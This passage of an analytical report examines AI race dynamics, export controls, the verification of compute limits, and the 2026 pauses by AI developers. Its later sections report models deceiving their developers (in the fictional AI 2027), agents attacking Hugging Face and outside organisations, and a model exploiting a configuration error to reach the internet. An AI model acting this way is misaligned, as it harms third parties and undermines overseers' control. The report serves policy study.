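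p^(n−1) × b ≥ c, which means p ≥ (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

If pausing requires a sacrifice worth half the benefit, a state facing one rival must think it at least 50 per cent likely that the rival will comply. The required probability for each of the other states rises to 71 per cent with three states in all, 84 per cent with five and 91 per cent with eight. A government that fears the race more needs less trust in the others. If the sacrifice is worth only a fifth of the benefit, the required probability is 20 per cent with two states and 80 per cent with eight.

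Game theorists call this kind of situation a Stag Hunt. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) retells a version in which hunters surround a stag and all eat well if everyone stays in place. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so the only reason to leave is fear that someone else will.

The calculation uses the same p for every state, but some states are more likely than others to keep a pause. Suppose Washington thinks China is 60 per cent likely to keep one and three allies are 95 per cent likely each. The chance that all four keep it is 51 per cent. Leaving out the allies raises this only to 60 per cent, while leaving out China raises it to 86 per cent. A smaller group therefore helps mainly when it excludes the least reliable state, and a pause is unlikely to work without China.

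### When states can punish cheating

States deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats today may suffer for it later. Suppose that in each period, each of n states can hold back. A state that holds back gives up c and provides a benefit b to every state, including itself. Assume that b < c, so no state would hold back alone, and that c < nb, so all of them gain if all hold back. The states follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which they all hold back until one cheats, and none ever holds back again after that.

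How well this works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state values the next period relative to the present one. A state that keeps the agreement gets nb − c in every period, which is worth (nb − c)/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets (n − 1)b once, from the others' restraint, and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

(nb − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (n − 1)b, which means δ ≥ (c − b)/((n − 1)b).

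With b fixed, this threshold falls as n grows, because a state that cheats loses the benefit of more partners' restraint. The threshold rises with n if each state's restraint instead produces a fixed total benefit B, shared equally among the n states, and c is smaller than B. In that case b = B/n, and the condition becomes δ ≥ (nc − B)/((n − 1)B).

| Frontier states | Trust needed if one violation ruins the pause (c/b = 0.5) | δ needed, fixed benefit to each state (c = 1.5, b = 1) | δ needed, fixed total benefit (c = 1.5, B = 2) |
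|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

The third column applies if each additional frontier state adds its own danger, which is removed when that state shows restraint. The last column applies if the total danger stays the same and each state accounts for a smaller share of it, for instance because more states are dividing up the same chips.

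These values of δ are all easy to meet if states can detect cheating quickly. For example, a government that values next year at 90 per cent of this year meets all of them when detection takes a year. The weak point is the assumption that there will be a next period. If a state could use AI to improve AI so fast that it gained a decisive advantage before anyone reacted, later punishment would not deter it, and the first model would be the better guide.

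Oye's remedy for this kind of problem is to divide an agreement into small steps, so that a state gains little by cheating on any one of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty includes a staged version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

### Whether states would carry out the punishment

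Grim trigger is also weak because, after a violation, every state would do better to forgive the cheat and start again than to abandon restraint forever, so a cheat may expect forgiveness. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore asks which agreements would survive if the parties could renegotiate. In the strategy he studies, a cheat must make amends by showing restraint for a time while the others do not.

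While the cheat makes amends, each of the others gets b. They would get nb − c if they forgave it immediately. They will insist on the punishment only if b is at least nb − c, which means

n ≤ 1 + c/b.

With the values in the table's third column, the limit is 2.5, so two states could sustain a full agreement but three could not, even though three need less patience under grim trigger. In Barrett's examples, the limit ranges from two states to 150. It is high only when each state's net gain is small, so states find it hardest to cooperate when they would gain most from it.

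The best theoretical support for having few frontier states is the usual finding that coalitions stay small when the gains from cooperation are large. Karp and Simon (2012) argue that this finding comes from particular examples, and they identify conditions under which large coalitions can form even when the gains are large.

Barrett also assumes that states outside an agreement enjoy its benefits anyway. He notes that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer discouraged such free riding by restricting trade between parties and non-parties. Restricting chip sales could serve the same purpose, since suppliers can sell to some states and refuse others. If only states that kept the pause could buy advanced chips, each would have a reason to join regardless of how many others there were.

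Oye gives more practical reasons why the number of parties matters. Each additional party makes interests harder to identify and terms harder to negotiate. He contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments had to resolve, with the crisis of 1914, which involved many. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future or cannot control its own officials. Retaliation against one cheat may also hurt everyone else, as when states punish a violation by abandoning restraint altogether.

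But limiting the number of frontier states also requires cooperation. Oye points out that a single supplier can defeat an embargo by selling the critical technology. Cooperation among the allies that supply chips and equipment is probably easier than cooperation with China, but it has to last as long as the policy does, and each supplier loses sales by taking part.

### What happens without an agreement

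The best-known model of an AI race leaves out treaties. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams that each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, so when μ is high, winning depends more on capability than on choosing less safety.

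The model also includes enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. With e at 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero when μ is at least en. If all capabilities are public and μ is no greater than e, the probability is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). Setting μ to 1 and using the paper's formulas gives these results:

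| Teams | Capabilities unknown, full enmity | Capabilities public, full enmity | Capabilities public, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 67% |
| 8 | 88% | 89% | 78% |

In every column, the risk is lower with fewer teams. The percentages are illustrative, not forecasts, but their relative sizes are useful. Halving enmity among five teams lowers the risk about as much as cutting their number to two. A policy that removed three competitors but made the remaining two fully hostile would therefore not reduce the risk.

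Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. For μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of information. The risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the second team divided by the enmity between teams (e), up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.6 ahead chooses 0.6. This supports the argument that widening the American lead would make a race safer, but not that it would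 make a pause easier to agree. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder by preventing trust.

### Why two may be an awkward number

Some governments judge an agreement partly by whether a rival gains more from it than they do. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) finds that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when more states are involved.

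For example, two states consider a deal worth 1 to each, and each judges it by subtracting the average gain of all other states from its own. If they are the only two states, the result is zero and neither has a reason to sign. If there are three more states that gain nothing from the deal, the average rival gains 0.25 and each signatory comes out 0.75 ahead. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes Snidal's conclusion because he says it rests on two inaccurate assumptions.

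If Snidal is right, relative gains would hinder cooperation most in a world with only an American and a Chinese frontier developer. But his argument fits a pause imperfectly, because states outside a pause catch up with the signatories, whereas states outside a trade deal fall behind them. Snidal also finds that relative gains matter much less when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. If both governments believed that the race might kill everyone, neither would want to cheat on a pause that the other was keeping.

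It is not clear that either government believes this. Oye calls a situation Deadlock when at least one side prefers mutual competition to mutual restraint, and he suggests that analysts consider this explanation first when they observe a conflict. A president who thinks that "whoever wins AI wins" may prefer the race, in which case reducing the number of rivals would not change his mind.

### Why a pause still needs China

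Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company reached the same level. They think the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere.

If the United States paused for two years while China kept its present pace, a Chinese lag of 6.5 months would become a lead of 17.5 months, and a lag of 13 months would become a lead of 11. These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger, since Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and no plausible export control would give the United States a lead that long.

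A short pause does not require an agreement. American developers could stop for three months to investigate a dangerous result and still be ahead when they resumed. A longer lead makes such a pause easier.

### What the state behind would accept

For anything longer, China would have to prefer the pause to continuing the race. The values from *Racing to the Precipice* can be used to compare the two. If a race has a probability d of ending in disaster and a state otherwise wins with probability q, the race is worth

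(1 − d) × (1 − (1 − q)e)

to that state. The table takes e as 0.8, and all the numbers in it are illustrative.

| Situation | Value of the race to the state behind | Value of the race to the state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Close race (45% and 55% chances of winning), 10% risk of disaster | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Wide gap (20% and 80%), 10% risk of disaster | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Wide gap (20% and 80%), 30% risk of disaster | 0.25 | 0.59 |

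Suppose a pause would be worth 0.60 to each state. In the close race, both accept. With a wide gap and the same risk, the state behind is eager to pause, but the state ahead refuses because it expects to win. If the risk of disaster rises to 30 per cent, both accept again.

The two values in the first row add up to 1.08, as do those in the second, so a wider gap changes how the states would have to divide the gain from a pause but not the total gain. Both states would accept a pause that preserved the American lead, worth perhaps 0.80 to the United States and 0.40 to China, if the gap were wide, but China would reject it in a close race. Export controls may therefore get the United States better terms while making it less willing to accept equal ones.

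The trailing state may refuse a pause even when this calculation favours one. Its leaders may rate their chances higher than outsiders do, or expect them to improve as their chip industry grows. They may also fear that the leading state will resume first, from a stronger position, or use its existing models to extract further concessions. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States in 1922, but resented the ratio and withdrew from the naval treaties in the 1930s.

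On the other hand, a state that is losing the race has good reasons to want it to stop. A pause prevents the gap from growing, and the leader gives up more by accepting one. The trailing state also bears the risk of a disaster caused by the leader's AI, which it cannot control. If the pause restricts training but not chipmaking, the trailing state can use the time to build up its chip industry.

How much of its lead the United States would keep under a pause depends on what the parties freeze. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, but allow existing AI applications to stay in use. American companies would keep their better models but lose most of the advantage that their extra chips give them in training new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such an agreement would give up the American technological lead. Freezing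 the number of chips on each side would preserve much more of it.

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states usually have to bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt before they can enforce one. A government that cares a lot about the future is more likely to keep an agreement, but it also has more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live with them for longer.

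A wide gap can also make an agreement harder to enforce. In the repeated game with two states, a state keeps the agreement if δ is at least (c − b₁)/b₂, where b₁ is what it gains from its own restraint and b₂ what it gains from the other's. With c at 1.5 and both benefits at 1, the threshold is 0.50. If China is so far behind that its restraint is worth only 0.6 to the United States, the American threshold rises to 0.83, because China can no longer do much harm by resuming the race. The United States has less reason to keep its word as China weakens, and Chinese negotiators can be expected to notice.

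### Companies within one state

In a race without rules, each American developer counts as a separate team. With five American developers and one Chinese developer, public capabilities and full enmity, the formula gives a disaster risk of 86 per cent. Removing the Chinese developer lowers the risk to 83 per cent. If the Chinese developer stayed but the American developers acted as one team, the risk would be 67 per cent. The formula assumes that every team draws its capability from the same range, which ignores the American developers' lead. Still, it suggests that export controls leave most of this competition in place.

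A state has legal power over its companies that it lacks over other states. Barrett notes that courts can enforce a contract between firms where cooperation is legal, while a treaty has to be in each party's interest. An American law could require every domestic developer to stop, so none of them would have to trust the others. Without such a law, competition rules might prevent companies from arranging a pause among themselves, since, as Barrett points out, firms may be unable to negotiate openly where cooperation is illegal.

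The number of companies therefore matters to an international pause mainly because it affects whether a government can keep its promises. Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even in response to a rival's move. AI companies with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in data centres would have at least as strong a reason to resist a pause. China would have to judge both whether Washington was sincere and whether it could overcome that resistance.

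### Chips as something to trade

The strongest argument that controls help bring about a pause is that they give the United States something to offer. China has little reason to stop if it can buy as many chips as it wants and expects to catch up. If it is short of compute and falling further behind, it has more reason to agree, because it would probably lose a race. The United States could then offer to relax the controls as part of the agreement. If it lifted them beforehand, it would get nothing in return.

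Supporters add that the controls have existed since 2022, so most of the diplomatic damage has already occurred and lifting them would not fully repair it. Chips also make an agreement easier to enforce because suppliers can cut off a single violator, which is the selective punishment that Oye finds lacking in large groups. Under grim trigger, by contrast, one violation leads everyone to abandon the pause.

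*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, does not discuss a pause directly, but its objections to export controls also apply to one. It argues that smuggling weakens the controls and that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, so chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. It also calls American policy inconsistent, because the Trump administration relaxed controls on the H200 chip and imposed a 25 per cent tariff on it while Congress was trying to tighten the rules. Chatham House prefers to combine several measures, including compute thresholds and checks on who uses frontier models and cloud services, because an adversary would find it harder to evade them all at once.

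The objection about algorithms is currently the weakest of these. Chinese companies still rent and smuggle chips on a large scale, which they would not do if compute had lost its value. DeepSeek's success shows that companies can partly overcome a shortage, which makes additional chips less valuable to China but not worthless.

Inconsistent US policy does more damage, because a promise to supply chips in return for a pause is worth little if the next administration or Congress can withdraw it. Washington also offered some of its leverage for revenue when it allowed H200 sales in return for a tariff, with no safety condition. Beijing's reluctance to accept those sales suggests that China would concede little for finished chips, at least of that generation. It would probably value lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory more.

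Another difficulty is that compute offered in return for a pause gives the recipient the means to break the agreement. Proposals for a halt usually include export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the tools for enforcing a limit on training, and Scher and colleagues would keep them for states outside the agreement. The United States could still sell China chips for monitored data centres, where Chinese companies could run existing models but not train stronger ones. Supplying lithography machines would be much riskier, because China could keep using them to make chips after the agreement collapsed.

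Leverage also depends on China knowing what it would have to do to get the controls lifted. The United States introduced them in 2022 on military grounds and did not ask for a pause in return for lifting them. If Chinese leaders believe the controls are meant to keep their country behind permanently, they have no reason to expect relief in exchange for restraint, and they have a strong reason to invest in their own chip industry.

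## Is a limit on AI development easier to check when compute is concentrated?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would have to check that the other was complying. Inspectors would need to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, and whether anyone is using them to train a prohibited model. New chips are easier to count when few factories make them, but Western governments have poor records of smuggled chips and chips made in China.

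### What the draft agreement would require

A strict limit would require a lot of checking, as the agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in November 2025 shows. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any permitted run above 10^22, on site and in advance.

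Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Each country would therefore have 120 days to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a facility it had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were, but many smaller clusters would have to move. Each country would submit a register of its chips with their types, locations and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners could not report working chips as scrap and use them in secret.

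The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes could break the main limit and how easily outsiders could find them.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Chance of finding it | Target for registering all such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Hard to hide | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably findable | Day 1 |
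| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

A cluster of 1,000 chips is the most difficult case, because it could break the limit in under two weeks and intelligence agencies might not find it. Better algorithms would make smaller clusters dangerous too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, about 120 chips could do what 10,000 do now. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Inspectors would enforce this restriction by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work.

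### Counting chips and finding them

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on compute and rates how close each is to use. "Near-term" methods need engineering work but no new research. The ratings that matter most for checking a limit are these:

| Task | Method | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
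| Count chips | Trade data | Usable now | Smugglers falsify it |
| Count chips | Registry of serial numbers | Near-term | Misses chips already lost |
| Locate chips | Timing of signals | Near-term | Covers only chips that respond |
| Confirm a site's contents | Physical inspection | Usable now | Labour-intensive |
| Identify training | Cloud records and power use | Usable now | Weak against deliberate disguise |
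| Measure training | Counters on chips, proof of training | Needs research | Not ready for frontier training |
| Control training jointly | Approval codes from several states | Speculative | No prototype |

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. According to Scher and colleagues, most are made using versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. Inspectors at those plants could record each chip and track it through packaging and delivery to a declared data centre. Under the draft agreement, any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan's disputed status complicates inspections, but Taiwan already accepts them at its nuclear facilities without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

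They also recommend keeping advanced chip development and supply chains in "a small group of countries" while governments prepare for an agreement. This resembles the case for allied control, but China would be one of the two leading members of their coalition. Once the agreement was in force, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. The plan therefore depends on there being few producers, and it would deny chips mainly to states that refused to join.

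To find chips already in use, governments would have to combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, satellite images and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would still have to go inside to see whether a building that used a lot of power held AI chips or, say, an aluminium smelter.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so inspectors could replace the cables between chips with slower ones. The chips could then run existing models but would be of little use for a large training run. Inspectors could also watch power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

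Cloud companies already collect much of the relevant data for billing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model under cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises training as something else. An operator could also split a training run into smaller jobs. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, which in theory its developers could have reported as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

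Inspectors could get stronger evidence by checking the training run itself. In proof-of-learning schemes, a developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, and an inspector repeats randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether they lead from one copy to the next. This could confirm a declared run, but it would not reveal an undeclared one on the same chips. To detect that, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the time the chips were running. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared work accounted for all but 100,000 of them, the missing hours would be enough for 3.6 × 10^23 operations at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, which is more than a third of the draft's main limit.

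Counters built into the chips could make this accounting automatic. The H100 already has performance counters, but they are meant for debugging, and an owner with physical access could probably tamper with them. Outsiders can also verify what software a single Nvidia chip is running, but Ansari reports that this does not yet work across the thousands of chips in a frontier training run. Until such tools are secure, Scher and colleagues would either station inspectors at data centres permanently or have the chips switched off.

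Resistance to tampering does not have to be perfect. Ansari argues that a state could break into individual chips in a laboratory but could not do this to thousands of them at a reasonable cost. Attacks would only need to leave traces that inspectors could find, much as broken seals alert nuclear inspectors. A back door a state introduced during design or manufacture would be a more serious threat because it could affect every chip in a production run.

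### Location checks in late 2026

A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. If the reply takes time t, the chip can be no further away than

distance = (speed of light × t) ÷ 2.

Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 kilometres apart, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A faster reply would prove that the chip was closer to Singapore than Shenzhen is. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem further away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

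Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the most prominent commercial tool of this kind. A data-centre operator installs a program that collects readings from the chips, including network delay, and sends them to Nvidia. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), the chips sign these readings with a digital certificate built in at the factory. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool's cryptographic check of a chip's authenticity works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and so not on older chips such as the H100.

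The tool was voluntary at first. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI compute) outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were Blackwells, 100,000 chips would be only about 1 per cent of the world's AI compute by ChinaTalk's April count. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not said when companies must comply, which chips the requirement covers, or what happens to companies that refuse.

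Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can confirm the location only of chips that report to it, and a smuggler can choose not to install it. If a registry shows that a chip should be reporting, a missing report gives inspectors a reason to visit. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. But Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the company cannot use the software to disable a chip that turns up in the wrong country.

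A supplier's own checks may not be enough, as the case of Megaspeed suggests. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company under investigation for diverting chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in the autumn that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Megaspeed moved about $12 billion of Nvidia processors into China between March 2024 and June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but CafeF reports that by 3 December Huang had acknowledged that some chips had reached China.

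The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks a legal condition of exporting advanced chips and require exporters to report suspected diversion. Teleamazonas presents the new requirement in Nvidia's announcement as company policy and mentions no such law. If the law required the checks, Nvidia would find it harder to relax them when sales were at stake.

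The bill and Nvidia's policy are both meant to help American officials find chips that have left approved sites abroad, so neither would do much to verify an agreement with China. China would need evidence about data centres in the United States, and would hardly accept an American company's word.

### Does denying chips to China make its compute easier to check?

Export controls probably make checking easier in states with few chips and no domestic chip industry. If a country has only a handful of large data centres and every supplier keeps records, inspectors can be fairly confident that nobody there is training a frontier model. The controls also keep China's total number of chips lower than it would be with unrestricted sales, which leaves fewer to track.

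However, restricting exports makes it harder to establish how many AI chips China has. When Nvidia sells a chip openly to a Chinese company, there is an invoice, a serial number and a delivery address. A smuggled chip may still be recorded as belonging to a data centre in Malaysia, and the count would then be too high there and too low in China. Its owner also has a reason not to declare it, because doing so could expose the suppliers.

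Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for compute smuggled into China is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. A year earlier, Scher and colleagues gave a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s. If China declared 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, American officials could not tell from Epoch AI's figures whether the declaration was complete or left out as many as 1.3 million. Even if they traced 99 per cent of an undeclared 1.3 million, the remaining 13,000 could be used to exceed the draft's main limit in less than a day.

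Those 13,000 chips would have to be in one place to work that fast, and inspectors could probably find a cluster of that size. If the chips were spread over 130 sites, they would be much harder to detect but also much less useful for training. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. A large error in the count is therefore less dangerous if inspectors are good at finding large clusters.

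The uncertainty could do political damage even if China were honest. An American official who believed the upper estimate would see a truthful declaration of 300,000 as proof of cheating. A similar dispute arose in 1992, when North Korea declared a small amount of separated plutonium and inspectors' samples indicated that it had produced more. North Korea refused further access and announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors could at least tell from the plutonium when it had been separated, but chips give off no radiation and carry no comparable record of their history.

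Western analysts can only estimate how many chips Huawei makes in China, but Huawei and its manufacturer presumably know. If China joined an agreement and opened those records and factories to inspectors, a limit could still be checked despite the separate supply chain. South Africa gave nuclear inspectors extensive access to its records and staff in the early 1990s, which let them reconcile its past production with its declared stock. Without similar cooperation from China, records from Nvidia and TSMC will cover a shrinking share of the country's compute as its own chip industry grows.

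Ansari suggests that between about 2032 and 2036, the concentration of chipmaking might stop giving governments enough leverage to impose monitoring hardware. By the estimate he cites, secure monitoring features would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if work began now, they would not be widespread until between about 2032 and 2035. Controls that speed up Chinese chipmaking could end this leverage sooner, while controls on chipmaking machines could make it last longer.

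The November 2026 rule on remote access could also make checking harder. The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are probably the easiest part of their compute to inspect, because they are in large commercial data centres whose operators keep records. If the companies replace them with smuggled or domestic chips, China will have less compute, but outsiders will know less about it. A government that expects no agreement may reasonably accept this trade-off, but one that hopes to negotiate a limit has more reason to want Chinese companies to use chips it can count.

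## Would the leading states use their lead to slow down?

If China refused a limit, or inspectors could not verify compliance, any slowdown by the United States would have to be unilateral. Supporters of chip controls say a lead makes this possible, because American developers could hold back for as long as China needs to catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that the United States could give up part of a healthy lead to get safety right, and that a lead of one or two years would leave far more room for this than a lead of a month or two.

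*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, imagines a leading state facing this choice. Staff at the leading American company find signs that their newest model is deceiving them, while a Chinese project is about two months behind. In one of the two endings, a committee of executives and officials votes to slow down. The company shuts the model off, returns to an older one, brings in outside researchers and trains successors whose reasoning people can read. The government also gives the company its American rivals' chips, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. Merging the American companies' compute therefore provides much of the time for safety work.

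When Amodei asked in September 2026 for "an extra year or two", he said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little to study. On this view, a month of delay is worth more the closer models are to being dangerous. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue for looser chip controls. If AI that far surpasses people is not close, a lead of a few years is worth less than the lost sales. Later evidence contradicts the article's claim that progress had reached a plateau by February. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

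### How long could the leader wait?

Let L be the lead in months, r the laggard's pace and s the leader's reduced pace, both as fractions of the leader's former pace. The laggard draws level after

T = L ÷ (r − s) months.

With a lead of six and a half months, the results are:

| China's pace | Leader stops | Leader at quarter speed | Leader at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's former pace | 6.5 months | 8.7 months | 13 months |
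| Three-quarters of it | 8.7 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| Half of it | 13 months | 26 months | never |

These are calendar months, and a leader that slows down without stopping gains less delay than the time it spends slowed. At half speed for 13 months, American developers would do six and a half months' work, so they would gain six and a half months of delay. If China keeps up its full pace, the total delay equals the lead, however the leader spreads it out. If China moves at three-quarters of that pace, stopping gains 8.7 months and half speed gains 13, so slowing down early gains more delay than halting late.

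If the United States stopped completely for one year, it would avoid losing its lead only if China's pace fell to 54 per cent of the former American pace. For a two-year stop, China's pace would have to fall to 27 per cent.

A constant lag implies that China is advancing about as fast as the United States, but it might not keep that pace without new American models to distil. The essay *America First* points out that people who say China copies American models should worry less about China overtaking the United States. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty.

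However, a pause would probably not slow Chinese developers much until they had nearly caught up, because they could still copy the models that American companies had already released. They would lose that help only when they tried to go further. Withholding the newest models from the public would make catching up harder too.

AI's growing contribution to research also makes the length of the lead more uncertain. If American developers relied on their models for much of their last six months of progress, a Chinese company with weaker models might need more than six months to match it. But the company could speed up as its own models improved, or if its government pooled the country's chips.

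### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work during 2026, which gives some evidence about whether a leader would use its lead for safety.

On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed a restricted form of this work fairly quickly.

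OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company's second stated reason for slowing down was early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

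In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

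Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had earlier broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. On 30 November, it said it would postpone pretraining (the first stage of training) for its latest model from November to January, or later if Amodei was not satisfied with progress on safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

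OpenAI has paused training twice, for a total of 25 days, or about an eighth of a six-and-a-half-month lead. Both pauses followed a failure and ended once the company was satisfied with its repairs. They show that a leading developer will stop to fix a known fault, which is easier than stopping for a year to work on alignment in general.

Anthropic's delay is closer to what the argument requires, but it may achieve little because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would postpone full automation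 of that research by about two weeks if the company maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would postpone it by about two months.

### A promise to pause that depends on being ahead

Anthropic's written policy gives more direct evidence of how a lead affects a developer's willingness to stop. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company promised stronger safeguards as models became more capable, but it has since weakened some of its commitments. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its safety levels without having published the detailed warning tests for the fourth that it had promised in the policy's first version. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a spokesperson who called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed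 to an October 2024 revision.

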